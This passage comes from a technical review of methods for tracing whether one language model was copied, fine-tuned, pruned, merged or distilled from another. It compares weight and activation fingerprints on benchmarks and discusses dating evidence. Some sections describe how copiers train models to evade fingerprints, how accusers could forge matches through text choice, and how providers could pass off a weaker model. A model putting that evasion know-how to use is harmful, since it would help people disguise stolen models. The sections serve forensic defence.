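Thakur and Khoury then shuffled the hidden units in the instruction-following versions of four models. The plain cosine with the base model fell by 0.993 for Llama 2-7B, 0.949 for Llama 3-8B, 0.948 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 for Mistral-7B. Their own score changed by less than one ten-millionth. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the shuffled Llama 2 copy had at most 0.007 with its base. The independent OpenLLaMA had 0.089, so the plain cosine ranked it above the copy.

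The score requires two models of the same depth and width, and it fails if a copier rotates the coordinates that the layers pass to one another. Zhu and colleagues rotated a copy of Llama 2-7B this way without changing its outputs. Thakur and Khoury argue that this is impossible for models such as Llama because each coordinate has its own learned scale, but that seems too optimistic, since a copier can first multiply those scales into the next weight matrix.

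The score also can't produce p-values as small as those from matching hidden units, because its null distribution comes from independent models. With seven such models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8.

### Two ways of comparing attention weights

Attention layers contain similar pairs of matrices. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GhostSpec, which multiplies the query weights by the key weights and the value weights by the output weights, then keeps only the largest singular values of each product. Earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly changes the small singular values, so the large ones should change little. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment step pairs the layers up.

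| Suspect, compared with Llama 2-7B | Plain cosine | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 (fine-tuned) | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Llemma-7B (continued pretraining) | 0.505 | 0.953 |
| Reordered copy | 0.386 | 0.976 |
| Sheared-Llama-1.3B (pruned) | 0.000 | 0.889 |
| OPT-6.7B (unrelated) | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (unrelated) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GhostSpec works well on the derived models, but it gives the unrelated OPT-6.7B a score of almost exactly 0.5, the threshold Wang and colleagues chose. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input but not in which directions, so comparing them misses much of what makes a model unique. *Who Built This Model?* found closely matching singular values in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes from one series, although models in a series need not share any weights.

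Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, keep the directions and undo the reordering instead:

1. They take the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token, so each internal coordinate has one value per token.
2. They pair each coordinate of one model with a coordinate of the other that has similar values across the tokens, allowing for reversed signs.
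3. They rearrange the query and key weights to follow this pairing.
4. They compare the rearranged weights layer by layer with CKA, applied here to weights instead of activations, and average the results. CKA ignores the rotations that a copier could apply within these matrices.

Their benchmark has 60 derived pairs, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 unrelated pairs. Every derived pair scored higher than every unrelated one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5, whereas REEF averaged above 40 on the unrelated pairs.

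Qwen2.5-Coder was the most heavily trained descendant, with 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. Zeng and colleagues report its score as 135 standard deviations above the unrelated average, which works out at about 38 out of 100. Llama 3.2-1B, which was pruned and distilled from Llama 3.1-8B, had the narrowest margin, with a score of about 4. The 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models, so a score of 4 is much less secure than one of 38.

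AWM gives models from the same series scores as low as those it gives independent models. *Who Built This Model?* counts this as a weakness, but the low scores are correct if the developer trained each size from a separate random initialization.

### Different shapes and vocabularies

Ritch's method, Spanner, can compare models of any width by describing each layer in terms of tokens. It forms products like those above, then calculates how strongly each product connects every shared token to every other. The resulting table has one row and one column per shared token, whatever the models' widths. Rotating a model's internal coordinates doesn't change the table, because the token lists rotate along with the layers and the two effects cancel out.

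Spanner then measures the angle between the sets of tables from the two models. The angle is 0 for identical models and 1.571 radians, a right angle, for models with nothing in common. When Ritch deleted four of a model's 28 layers, the angle should in theory have been arccos √(24/28), or 0.388, and the measured angle matched this to five decimal places. Duplicating layers doesn't change the angle. Detection was almost as accurate with 64 randomly chosen shared tokens as with the full set.

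Long training is a bigger problem for Spanner than changes of shape. The median angle was 0.141 for fine-tuned models but 1.441 after continued pretraining, which is close to the 1.568 for independent models. Ritch also compared two Pythia training runs that began from the same weights and used nearly the same text. The angle between them grew from 0 to 1.46 by step 4,000 and to 1.55 by the end. A copy taken very early in pretraining would therefore look almost unrelated to the finished original.

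On the AWM benchmark, most weight methods did better than REEF, the only activation method in the comparison:

| Method | Data used | Different widths | Different depths | Chance that a derived pair outranks an unrelated one | Derived pairs found at a 1% false-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Method of *Who Built This Model?* | Weights | Yes | Yes | 95.9% | 66.7% |
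| Plain cosine | Weights | No | No | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| REEF | Activations | Yes | Partly | 77.8% | 30.0% |

The benchmark may favour AWM because AWM's developers assembled it. Spanner missed two derived pairs, but one involves the Nvidia model whose parent label is doubtful. AWM's code replaces that model with a different one.

### What activations still add

REEF's poor result doesn't show that activations are inferior in general, because the benchmark leaves out the tests that match hidden units by their activations. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment on small GPT-2-style models, the activation method SVCCA ranked a derived pair above an unrelated one 99 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for CKA. REEF's weakness again depends on the reference model. Wang and colleagues found that two models unrelated to Llama 2-7B had REEF scores of 0.25 and 0.27, but two unrelated to Mistral-7B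 scored 0.75 and 0.83, close to the 0.85 to 0.89 of its real descendants.

Comparing weights avoids having to run the models, but when there are many models, summarising each one once saves far more time and money. AWM compares one pair in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card, but it has to start afresh for each pair. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another would take AWM 86 days and cost $3,704. PhyloLM, which runs every model on 128 prompts and compares the replies, would take about 12 hours and cost $21, slightly less than Spanner.

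Activations have two clearer advantages. An accused company might let an examiner record activations on its own machines but refuse to hand over the weights. Comparing activations also requires fewer assumptions about how a copier might have changed the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, REEF gave reordered and rescaled copies of Llama 2-7B a score of 1.0000 without any information about which transformation to undo. An examiner with full access would do well to start with the weights and use activations as a check, particularly when the weights don't match but other evidence points to copying.

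### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

Comparing weights can also show how much each parent contributed to a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA tool does this by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of weights from a roughly 15-gigabyte model. It chooses positions by a fixed rule, so it reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. Most merging methods set each weight to roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights at that position, so the sampled weights follow the same average.

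Suppose two weights are (11, 10) in parent A, (10, 12) in parent B and (10.6, 10.8) in the merged model. Subtracting A from the other two leaves (−0.4, 0.8) for the merged model and (−1, 2) for B. The first is 0.4 times the second, so B's share is 40 per cent and A's is 60. The subtraction matters because real merge parents usually have a common base and their weights are nearly parallel, so many mixtures of the raw weights would fit almost equally well. The differences left after subtraction are much easier to tell apart.

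Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B blends two Mistral descendants in proportions that vary from layer to layer. For the attention weights, the recovered proportions correlated at 0.999 with the published ones, and the largest error was 0.048. Monarch-7B has three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

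Even so, the tool labelled the Monarch result ambiguous. It confirms a merge only if the mixture leaves at least 30 per cent less error than the best single parent, but Monarch's reduction was only 22 per cent. An ordinary fine-tuned sibling can reach about 25 per cent by chance, so a looser rule would mislabel some siblings as merges.

The examiner also has to supply the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was on the candidate list. Without it, the tool divided the shares among more distant ancestors and gave one grandparent 0.44, which doesn't match any actual step in making the model. The method doesn't work for merges that change the number of layers.

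Reordering the hidden units would spoil the sampled comparison, as it does the plain cosine, but the tool's separate comparison of singular values should still work. A model that matches on singular values but not position by position is worth examining more closely, because there is no reason to reorder units in ordinary training.

### Finding the parent with a third model

Like the p-values from matched units, these similarity scores are the same whichever model is older, and they can't rule out a common parent. A common parent should be closer to each child than the children are to each other, which the examiner can test with a copy of the possible parent. Ritch checked this on documented families, and it held for 79 per cent of 450 triples in one collection and 75 per cent of 165 in another, so distances alone would often give the wrong history.

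Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use angles instead. To decide which of two models is the parent, the examiner picks a third from the same family as a witness. For each candidate, the examiner then calculates the cosine between the directions from its weights to those of the other two models. The lower cosine indicates the parent. In a two-dimensional example, the parent's weights are at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moves one child to (3, 0) and another to (0, 4). The second child is the witness. From the parent, the directions to the two children form a right angle, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness are (−3, 0) and (−3, 4), so their cosine is 9/(3×5) = 0.6.

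Separate fine-tuning runs move the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the cosine between weight differences averaged 0.023 when measured from parents and 0.553 when measured from children. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 per cent of cases with one witness, and in 99.4 per cent when Li and colleagues averaged over every available witness. Older rules based on the size or distribution of the weights were right 74 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4 per cent.

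The method tends to fail when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when both have changed in similar ways. For example, if the child's weights moved a quarter as far as the witness's, the cosine between the two changes has to be below 0.125 for the method to work.

A deeper problem is that the angles contain no information about time. In the example, the model at (3, 0) could be the original. Its developer could have trained it into the model at (0, 0), which someone else then trained into the model at (0, 4). The distances and cosines would be the same, so the rule would still identify the model at (0, 0) as the parent of the one at (3, 0). This rarely matters in Li and colleagues' data, where each family consists mostly of one base model and its direct descendants. In a dispute, however, the accused developer could claim this other history, and the distances and angles could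 not rule it out.

### Following what each model learned

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the gains from fine-tuning to work out which model came first. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model assigns to that task's training examples, and the model's descendants normally inherit much of that gain. To score a possible parent and child, the method takes the child's largest gain over the parent and subtracts either the second-largest gain or the largest loss, whichever is bigger. Suppose model P gained 0.5 on maths over the base model, and model C gained 0.5 on maths and 0.4 on translation. The pair scores 0.4 with P as the parent and −0.4 with C as the parent, so P is more likely to be the parent.

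- From P to C, only translation improves, so the score is 0.4.
- From the base model to C, two tasks improve, so the score is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
- From C to P, nothing improves and translation gets worse, so the score is −0.4.

P is therefore the best candidate for C's parent. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

The experiments used 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method found the right parent for 74 per cent of models when it had the training examples, but only 56 per cent with fresh examples of the same tasks. Naming the base model as every model's parent would score 32 per cent. A simpler variant, which compares the sets of tasks each model has learned, reached 84 per cent with the training examples and 50 per cent without them. Both versions require a complete tree without merges and an examiner who knows every task.

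Comparing the weights directly is easier when they are available. In the same experiments, linking models by the distance between their weights recovered every parent–child link in every tree, but not its direction. Once the examiner knows the root, the directions follow, because every link must point away from it. The probability method is therefore most useful for services that disclose probabilities but not weights. Its main tests also take the root as given, although the root is in dispute when two developers each claim the original.

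*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one claimed parent at a time. The claimant supplies the parent's weights, its initial weights and a set of test prompts. The examiner builds an artificial model by adding the parent's weights to the initial weights and subtracting the child's. For example, a weight that started at 0.1, reached 0.5 in the parent and 0.6 in the child becomes 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0. This model is meant to represent what fine-tuning changed. The parent, the child and the artificial model all answer the prompts, and a trained network checks whether the answers of the child and the artificial model together account for the parent's.

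For language models, the method recognised 97 per cent of descendants in a Llama 3.1-8B family and 99 per cent in a Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false-match rates of 2 and 1 per cent. It also separated direct parents from other relatives well. In a Llama 3 family, a true parent had a 97.7 per cent chance of ranking above a false one. The score falls with each generation. In one set of image classifiers, it was typically about 0.85 for parents, 0.55 for grandparents and 0.4 for great-grandparents, against 0.2 or less for unrelated models. Heavy pruning makes detection much less reliable in language models, although removing half the weights also seriously damages the model.

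The method requires the initial weights, which are not always available. Shang and colleagues could not get those of Llama 3.1-8B, so they substituted the released model and treated its fine-tuned versions as the parents. Their Llama results therefore concern fine-tunes of fine-tunes, not descent from Llama 3.1-8B itself. Choosing a model's parent over its grandparent is also a different task from telling which of two models is the parent and which is the child. Swapping parent and child changes the artificial model, but after light fine-tuning both versions of it stay close to the initial weights, so the scores may differ little.

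### Dated checkpoints, logs and commitments

The models give only partial evidence of which came first, so an examiner will often need dated records. If the reference model was public before the suspect model existed, the release dates may be enough. The owner of a secret model has to prove that it existed by a certain date without publishing it.

A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can show that a model's weights existed by a certain date. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, so, as Thakur and Khoury point out, a hash can't recognise a modified copy. To date the original, the owner publishes its hash before any dispute and later shows the examiner the file, which must produce the same string. A similarity test then connects the suspect model to the dated file.

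A hash shows that someone had the weights by the date it was published, but not that they trained them, since a thief could publish the hash of a stolen model. A series of checkpoints is better evidence, provided the developer committed to each one as training progressed and the series begins with random weights. A thief with only the finished weights would have to fabricate the earlier checkpoints, so such a series supports the claim that the reference model was trained from its own random start. If true, that claim rules out descent from the suspect or from an unknown third model.

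An examiner can check such a series for consistency and use SeedPrints to test whether the finished model matches its claimed starting weights. In Pythia's real checkpoints, Ritch found that the squared Spanner distance to the final model shrinks almost in proportion to the sum of the remaining learning rates, a measure of how much training is left. A sudden jump in a claimed series would need an explanation, such as a switch to someone else's weights. Ritch did not test the method against deliberate deception, so a smooth series is weaker evidence than a jump.

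Training logs add the data order, settings and computing time, but a developer could have written a log afterwards unless an outsider dated it at the time. Schemes such as proof-of-learning rely on records kept during training, and Thakur and Khoury note that models already in circulation lack such records. Shang and colleagues assume that the hosting platform stores each model's initial weights, which would stop a false claimant from replacing them later. Suspects have as much reason as owners to keep these records, because a dated series of checkpoints from a random start is also the best defence against a mistaken match.

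## Testing whether a match survives modification and disguise

The developer of a suspect model has usually fine-tuned it before an examiner sees it, and may also have compressed it, merged it with other models or tried to hide its origin. Activation methods are useful in a dispute only if derived models still score well above independent ones after such changes. Researchers have tested ordinary modifications quite thoroughly but have run only a few small tests of deliberate evasion.

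### Fine-tuning

REEF and the Functional Network Fingerprint (FNF) were tested on many of the same Llama 2 descendants. Zhang and colleagues tested REEF by comparing each descendant with the base version of Llama 2-7B on 200 TruthfulQA samples, while Liu and colleagues tested FNF by comparing the descendants with Llama 2's chat version on ten Wikipedia passages. Liu and colleagues also report scores for the same pairs using CKA, the formula behind REEF.

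| Descendant | Tokens of further training | REEF | FNF | CKA in the FNF tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.596 | 0.740 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.998 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| Llemma-7B | about 700 billion | 0.996 | 0.833 | 0.970 |

Llemma's extra training used about a third as many tokens as the 2 trillion Meta used for Llama 2, and REEF still gave it a score of 0.996. However, the last column shows that the same formula can give noticeably lower scores with another reference model and other texts, so REEF's near-perfect scores depend partly on the test conditions.

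Vicuna's low FNF score is odd, because Vicuna had by far the least extra training of the four models and its weights are almost identical to the base model's. Vicuna and the chat version are siblings, meaning that different developers fine-tuned them from the same base. That probably doesn't explain the low score, because the other three models are also siblings of the chat version and score much higher. Vicuna's CKA score fell too, so the cause is probably in the activations rather than in how FNF groups neurons. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Comparing Vicuna with the base model on a few dozen new passages would show whether it comes from the choice of reference, the choice of texts or something about Vicuna.

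Zhang and colleagues present REEF as far more durable than a plain comparison of weights, but their figures for the plain comparison look wrong. They report a cosine of 0.025 between WizardMath-7B, another Llama 2 descendant, and its base. The AttnDiff paper, by a different Zhang and colleagues, reports 0.997 for the same model and measure. For Llemma, the REEF paper reports 0.010 and the AttnDiff paper 0.505, which matches the figure in Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec paper.

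The AttnDiff experiments also suggest that REEF misses more derivatives than its own tests imply. Of 36 Llama 2 derivatives, REEF scored 28 at or above the usual cut-off of 0.5 and missed eight. Fifteen of the 36 are fine-tuned or pruned models with published REEF scores above 0.92, so the eight misses must be among the other 21. Some of these 21 had undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it on most chat models, but REEF's original tests did not examine it as a separate kind of modification.

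### Pruning

Pruning can change activations more abruptly than fine-tuning because it removes part of the model at once. Liu and colleagues used four pruning methods to remove half the weights from Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2-7B, then compared each pruned model with its original.

| Method | What it removes | Llama 2 chat, FNF | Llama 2 chat, CKA | Vicuna, FNF | Vicuna, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
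| Wanda | Individual weights | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Shortened LLaMA | Whole layers | 0.597 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.910 |
| FLAP | Neurons and channels | 0.617 | 0.824 | 0.910 | 0.986 |
| Wanda-sp | Neurons and channels | 0.501 | 0.277 | 0.675 | 0.001 |

CKA scored at least 0.82 with three of the pruning methods but failed with Wanda-sp, where it gave the pruned Vicuna and its original a lower similarity score than any unrelated model in the same paper received. FNF's scores never fell that low, but its 0.501 for Llama 2 was only 0.001 above the cut-off, and it scored models from different families as high as 0.377.

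The amount of pruning doesn't explain the differences in either score, because every model in the table lost the same share of its weights. CKA may have failed because a few neurons with very large values can dominate the score. If pruning removes or disturbs those neurons, the score can fall sharply even if the rest of the model responds much as before. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation or report how well the pruned models worked, though they note that a poor choice of pruning method can damage a model.

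Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama 2-7B by up to 90 per cent, or removed up to 27 of its 32 layers, and REEF still matched it to the original. But the most heavily pruned models predicted text very badly, so someone who had copied the model would be unlikely to release them.

Sheared-Llama is a more realistic case, because its developers pruned the model and then retrained it to make it useful again. Retraining raised REEF's measure of similarity between its activations and the original's from 0.937 to 0.968 for the version with 1.3 billion weights, and from 0.928 to 0.970 for the version with 2.7 billion. If this holds more widely, copiers who retrain a pruned model to repair it will also make it easier to match to the original.

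### Merging

The main merging test uses EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese model that combines the weights of three parent models. Its similarity scores with the parents were 0.960, 0.844 and 0.959 under FNF; 0.964, 0.953 and 0.937 under REEF; and between 0.956 and 1.000 under AttnDiff.

This was an easy test, because the merged model's weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with those of each parent, so all four models are evidently close relatives. None of the three groups compared EvoLLM-JP with a relative that was not a parent. The scores therefore show that activations can still be used to identify a model's family after a merge, but not which members of the family were merged. The weights are much better suited to that, as modelDNA showed by recovering merge recipes.

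A parent model is harder to detect when it contributed only a small share of a merged model's weights. The developers of dot-v2.7 merged in a small proportion of TinyLlama's weights, and none of the methods in one comparison detected the link between the two models. A thief could gain little from so small a share, but a licence might still cover its use.

Zhang and colleagues also list FuseLLM and FuseChat as merged models. FuseLLM's developers trained Llama 2 on the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT, so those two models contributed no weights. REEF's scores of 0.67 and 0.62 for them are therefore not evidence about merged weights. The three scores for FuseChat match those for three versions of Sheared-Llama to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

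### A benchmark with common conditions

Scores from different groups are hard to compare because each group chose its own reference models, texts and derivatives. Shao and colleagues' LeaFBench tests several methods on the same models. It has 149 model instances from seven base models and covers 13 modification techniques. Some of these techniques alter the weights, while others, such as adding a system prompt or letting the model look up documents, change only how an operator uses the model. A white-box test therefore has fewer than 149 distinct models to compare, probably the 65 that a later paper counts in the benchmark.

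REEF had an 89.6 per cent chance of ranking a derived model above an unrelated one. The results varied with the type of modification:

| Modification | Chance that REEF ranks a derived model above an unrelated one |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 99.1% |
| Small trained add-on | 98.6% |
| Merging | 93.6% |
| Compression to lower numerical precision | 85.1% |
| Other fine-tuning | 84.3% |

The two weight-based methods in the benchmark scored at least 98 per cent in every row.

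Lower precision hurts REEF surprisingly badly, given that rounding the weights barely changes what a model computes. The choice of base model may partly explain this. REEF ranked every derivative of Mistral-7B above every unrelated model, even though Wang and colleagues found that unrelated models can also score well above 0.5 when compared with Mistral. It ranked derivatives above unrelated models only 82 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 77 per cent for TinyLlama and 75 per cent for Llama 2-7B.

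For Llama 2, as with Wanda-sp, CKA seems to recognise most derivatives easily and to fail completely on a few. Shao and colleagues report one summary figure for false-match rates below 5 per cent and another for all rates. If they used the standard scale, both correspond to an average detection rate of about 75 per cent. Loosening the cut-off therefore added almost no detections, and the undetected quarter must have scored below nearly every unrelated model. The benchmark has at least seven derivatives for each base model, so that quarter may be only two or three models.

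This makes a high score much more informative than a low one. With a cut-off that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated models, REEF detected 63 per cent of derivatives, so a match is 63 times as likely for a derivative as for an unrelated model. A failure to match is only about 2.7 times as likely for an unrelated model as for a derivative, which is weak evidence of independence. An examiner who began with even odds that a suspect model was a derivative would still put the probability at about 27 per cent after a negative result.

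### Rewriting a model without changing its outputs

When a copier changes a model's weights but not its outputs, it is often possible to determine mathematically whether a method still works. The table covers three such changes: reordering the hidden units, multiplying all of them by the same number, and rotating the coordinates of the vectors that layers pass to one another.

| Method | Reordering | Equal scaling | Rotation |
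|---|---|---|---|
| CKA on activations (REEF) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AttnDiff | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| TrFP | Unchanged | Ratios unchanged, distances change | Unchanged |
| Correlations between neurons | Unchanged apart from their order | Unchanged | Changes |
| FNF | At least 0.997 in tests | At least 0.983 in tests | No published test |
| Refusal direction | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |

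AttnDiff does well here because it uses attention maps rather than hidden units, and a change of coordinates that preserves the model's outputs normally leaves those maps unchanged.

FNF has no proof of invariance, but its high scores after reordering make sense because independent component analysis treats the neurons as unordered observations. The small deviations from 1 are probably numerical error. Rotation is a more serious problem because it replaces every neuron with a mixture of many. FNF looks for groups of individual neurons, and a rotated copy may have no corresponding groups. Running FNF on a rotated copy, like the one Zhu and colleagues made from Llama 2-7B, would be a simple way to check.

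Zhang and colleagues state that CKA is unaffected by "column-wise scaling", which suggests that each neuron could have its own multiplier. However, their proof for REEF uses one multiplier for all neurons, and the claim is false when the multipliers differ, as the earlier example with the stretched neuron showed. Their experiment used a single factor of 0.8 and gave a CKA of 1.0000 for three models, as the proof guarantees.

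In practice, this gap matters less if the examiner records activations between layers. In Llama and similar models, each layer starts by dividing every token's list of numbers by the list's overall size. If a copier stretched some coordinates more than others, this division would give different results and change the model's outputs. The copier could still reorder, rotate or equally scale the coordinates without changing the outputs, but none of these affects CKA. MLPs have no such division inside them, so CKA scores from there are less reliable.

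### Training a model to avoid detection

Someone who knows which method an examiner will use could train a copied model to lower its similarity score. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for REEF with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. They trained it on restaurant descriptions and added a penalty for resembling the original. Its internal similarity to the original stayed high at every penalty strength they tried. When they trained with the penalty alone, similarity fell, but the model answered every prompt with strings such as "and and and". Zhang and colleagues conclude that copiers can't escape REEF in this way without making the model useless.

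The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. REEF compares internal activations, but the training penalized similarity between the models' outputs. A copier would want to change the activations while keeping the outputs good. This training pushed the outputs away from those of a working model, so it is unsurprising that the model broke. The test also used only one small model and trained only a small add-on.

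*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) tested a fingerprint based on weights, not activations, against stronger attempts to modify or disguise a model. The method multiplies the query and key weights in each of the first eight attention layers, takes the 256 largest singular values and eigenvalues, and measures the distance between the two models' lists. A distance below 24 counts as a match. Llama 2-7B is 0.8 from its chat version and 12.7 from CodeLlama, while the ten unrelated models are at least 34 away. However, a version of Sheared-Llama that had been pruned but not retrained scored 23.3, just under the cutoff.

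In the first attack, the researchers trained Llama 2-7B to increase its distance from the original. After nine steps, the model predicted text worse than they considered acceptable, but the distance was still below 17. In the second attack, they trained Llama 2-7B to look like Qwen2.5-7B, which would hide the real ancestor and suggest a false one. After 15 steps, the model's perplexity on one set of texts was 4,071, roughly equivalent to choosing among 4,071 equally likely tokens. Its distance to Qwen had fallen only from 57.4 to about 52.7, and its distance to the original was still about 6.1.

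This test is more demanding than REEF's because the attackers knew exactly how the fingerprint worked. But training that ruins a model within 15 steps is a crude attack, and the model may have collapsed as much because of the training settings as because of the fingerprint's strength. Someone who has avoided the cost of pretraining a large model could spend far more on an attack.

A test of AttnDiff shows that evasion doesn't have to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a derived Gemma 2 model for 96 steps to hide its attention pattern on prompt pairs that had leaked to the attacker. They then measured its similarity to the reference model on the leaked pairs and on 60 new ones.

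| Leaked pairs | Score on leaked pairs | Score on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.988 |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.988 |

The attack lowered the AttnDiff score on the 12 leaked pairs from 0.992 to 0.738, slightly below the 0.751 average for unrelated models in the comparison of seven families. But the score on new pairs barely changed. The attacked models also predicted ordinary text better than before, with perplexity falling from 27.7 to between 22 and 24, although ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps brought it below 20.

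Examiners should keep their prompts private and replace any that leak. However, the attack did not directly target the score that AttnDiff uses, and the researchers warn that a test on one pair of models with 96 steps can't show resistance to an unrestricted attacker. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* also reports that TrFP withstood adaptive attacks.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. This shows that surviving ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that a fingerprint will survive a determined opponent. Shao and colleagues describe the weaknesses behind this result as belonging to black-box methods, so it doesn't show that activation methods can be defeated, but no comparable study has tested them.

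### Forged matches

If the score depends on the texts, an accuser can also cheat by trying several collections and reporting the one that gives an innocent developer's model the highest score. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, measured this risk by using REEF to compare Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated models on five collections of 200 texts.

| Texts | REEF scores of unrelated models | Models at or above 0.5 |
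|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong) | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde (privacy scenarios) | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety questions and answers) | 0.43 to 0.52 | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 (snippets of film reviews) | 0.59 to 0.68 | 7 of 7 |

With the film reviews, all seven unrelated models would count as copies at the usual cut-off. An accuser could produce a false match just by choosing these texts, without altering either model or inventing data, and an honest examiner who chose them would do the same by accident. A simple safeguard is to run several models of known independent origin on the same texts. If they also score around 0.6, a suspect's score of 0.65 is not unusual.

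Specially constructed inputs are harder to detect. By changing only the tokens, the same researchers raised the similarity between Llama 2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28 to 95 per cent on HuRef, a fingerprint that combines weights with chosen tokens. The usual controls might not reveal such a forgery, because inputs tailored to one pair of models may not raise the scores of other pairs. Repeating the comparison with fresh inputs should expose it. Nobody has published the same attack on REEF or FNF, but both also depend on the inputs.

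The two kinds of cheating pull the choice of texts in different directions. To prevent evasion, the suspect's developer mustn't know the texts in advance, but if the accuser chooses them in secret, forgery becomes easier. A neutral examiner can deal with both problems in this order:

1. Both sides hand over their models, and the examiner records a hash of each.
2. The examiner fixes the method, the layer and the cut-off.
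3. The examiner draws texts at random from a large collection.
4. The examiner runs the same texts through both models and several independent ones.

Neither side can then adapt a model to the texts or choose texts to suit the models. The examiner should also publish every comparison, including any that showed no match. Otherwise, an accuser could commission several examinations and reveal only one.

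No choice of texts protects against a false reference model. An accuser could download an innocent developer's public model, fine-tune it a little and present the result as their own earlier work. Any good method would then find a real match, even though the accuser had copied the developer. Only dated evidence of the kind described earlier can show who copied whom.

The main argument for SELF is that it uses only weights, so an accuser cannot skew the result by choosing convenient texts. On LeaFBench, SELF found 97.9 per cent of derivatives at a false-match rate of 1 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent for REEF. An accuser could still train a model to imitate another model's fingerprint, but the failed imitation of Qwen suggests that this is much harder than choosing texts.

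### Checking that the examined model is the one in use

All of these tests assume that the examiner has the right model. If the suspect model runs behind an online service, the accused company could hand over an unrelated model instead of the one its customers use, and even a flawless comparison would find no match.

Shao and colleagues describe the possibility that a provider charges for an expensive model while secretly running a cheaper one. Checking the service's replies can help detect this, but it isn't conclusive. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that a provider can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one in fingerprint checks.

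Checking whether two models are identical is easier than tracing lineage. The black-box methods in LeaFBench had at most a 71 per cent chance of ranking a derived model above an unrelated one, because fine-tuning can change a model's replies a great deal. If the model the company handed over is the one in use, the examiner can run it with the same settings and should get the same next-token probabilities as the service, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the service returns only text, there is less to compare and the examiner would need many more prompts. The prompts should be private and look like ordinary customer requests, so that the company can't recognise them and send them to a different model.

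Many services also route each request to one of several models, so a stolen model might handle only a small share of the traffic. If it answers a random 5 per cent of requests, an examiner needs to send 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. If the service uses it only for a speciality such as legal questions, general prompts may never reach it.

Direct access to the company's machines gives stronger assurance. An examiner can hash the weight files that the production servers load and compare the result with the hash of the files under examination. The examiner could also record activations on those servers while they answer real requests, to avoid relying on a separate copy. Both checks cover only the time of the visit, so the examiner should arrange them at short notice and ask for server logs that show when the company last changed the model.

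## Telling distillation from copied weights

A developer who trains a model (the student) on the answers of a rival's model (the teacher) copies none of the teacher's weights. The order of the student's hidden units comes from its own random initialisation, so a test that matches hidden units should find the two models independent. That is correct, but of little use to a company that suspects distillation. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, cite reports from Google and Anthropic of a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation.

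Most students also start from an existing model's weights, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did from Qwen's. An examiner therefore has to identify both the model whose weights the suspect started from and the model whose text it learned from. These two models are easy to confuse if a student also comes to resemble its teacher internally.

### Does a student inherit its teacher's internal structure?

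FuseLLM, a version of Llama 2-7B trained on the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT, seems to show such inheritance. In the REEF paper, Zhang and colleagues count its scores of 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT as correct identifications, along with its score of 0.9996 with Llama 2.

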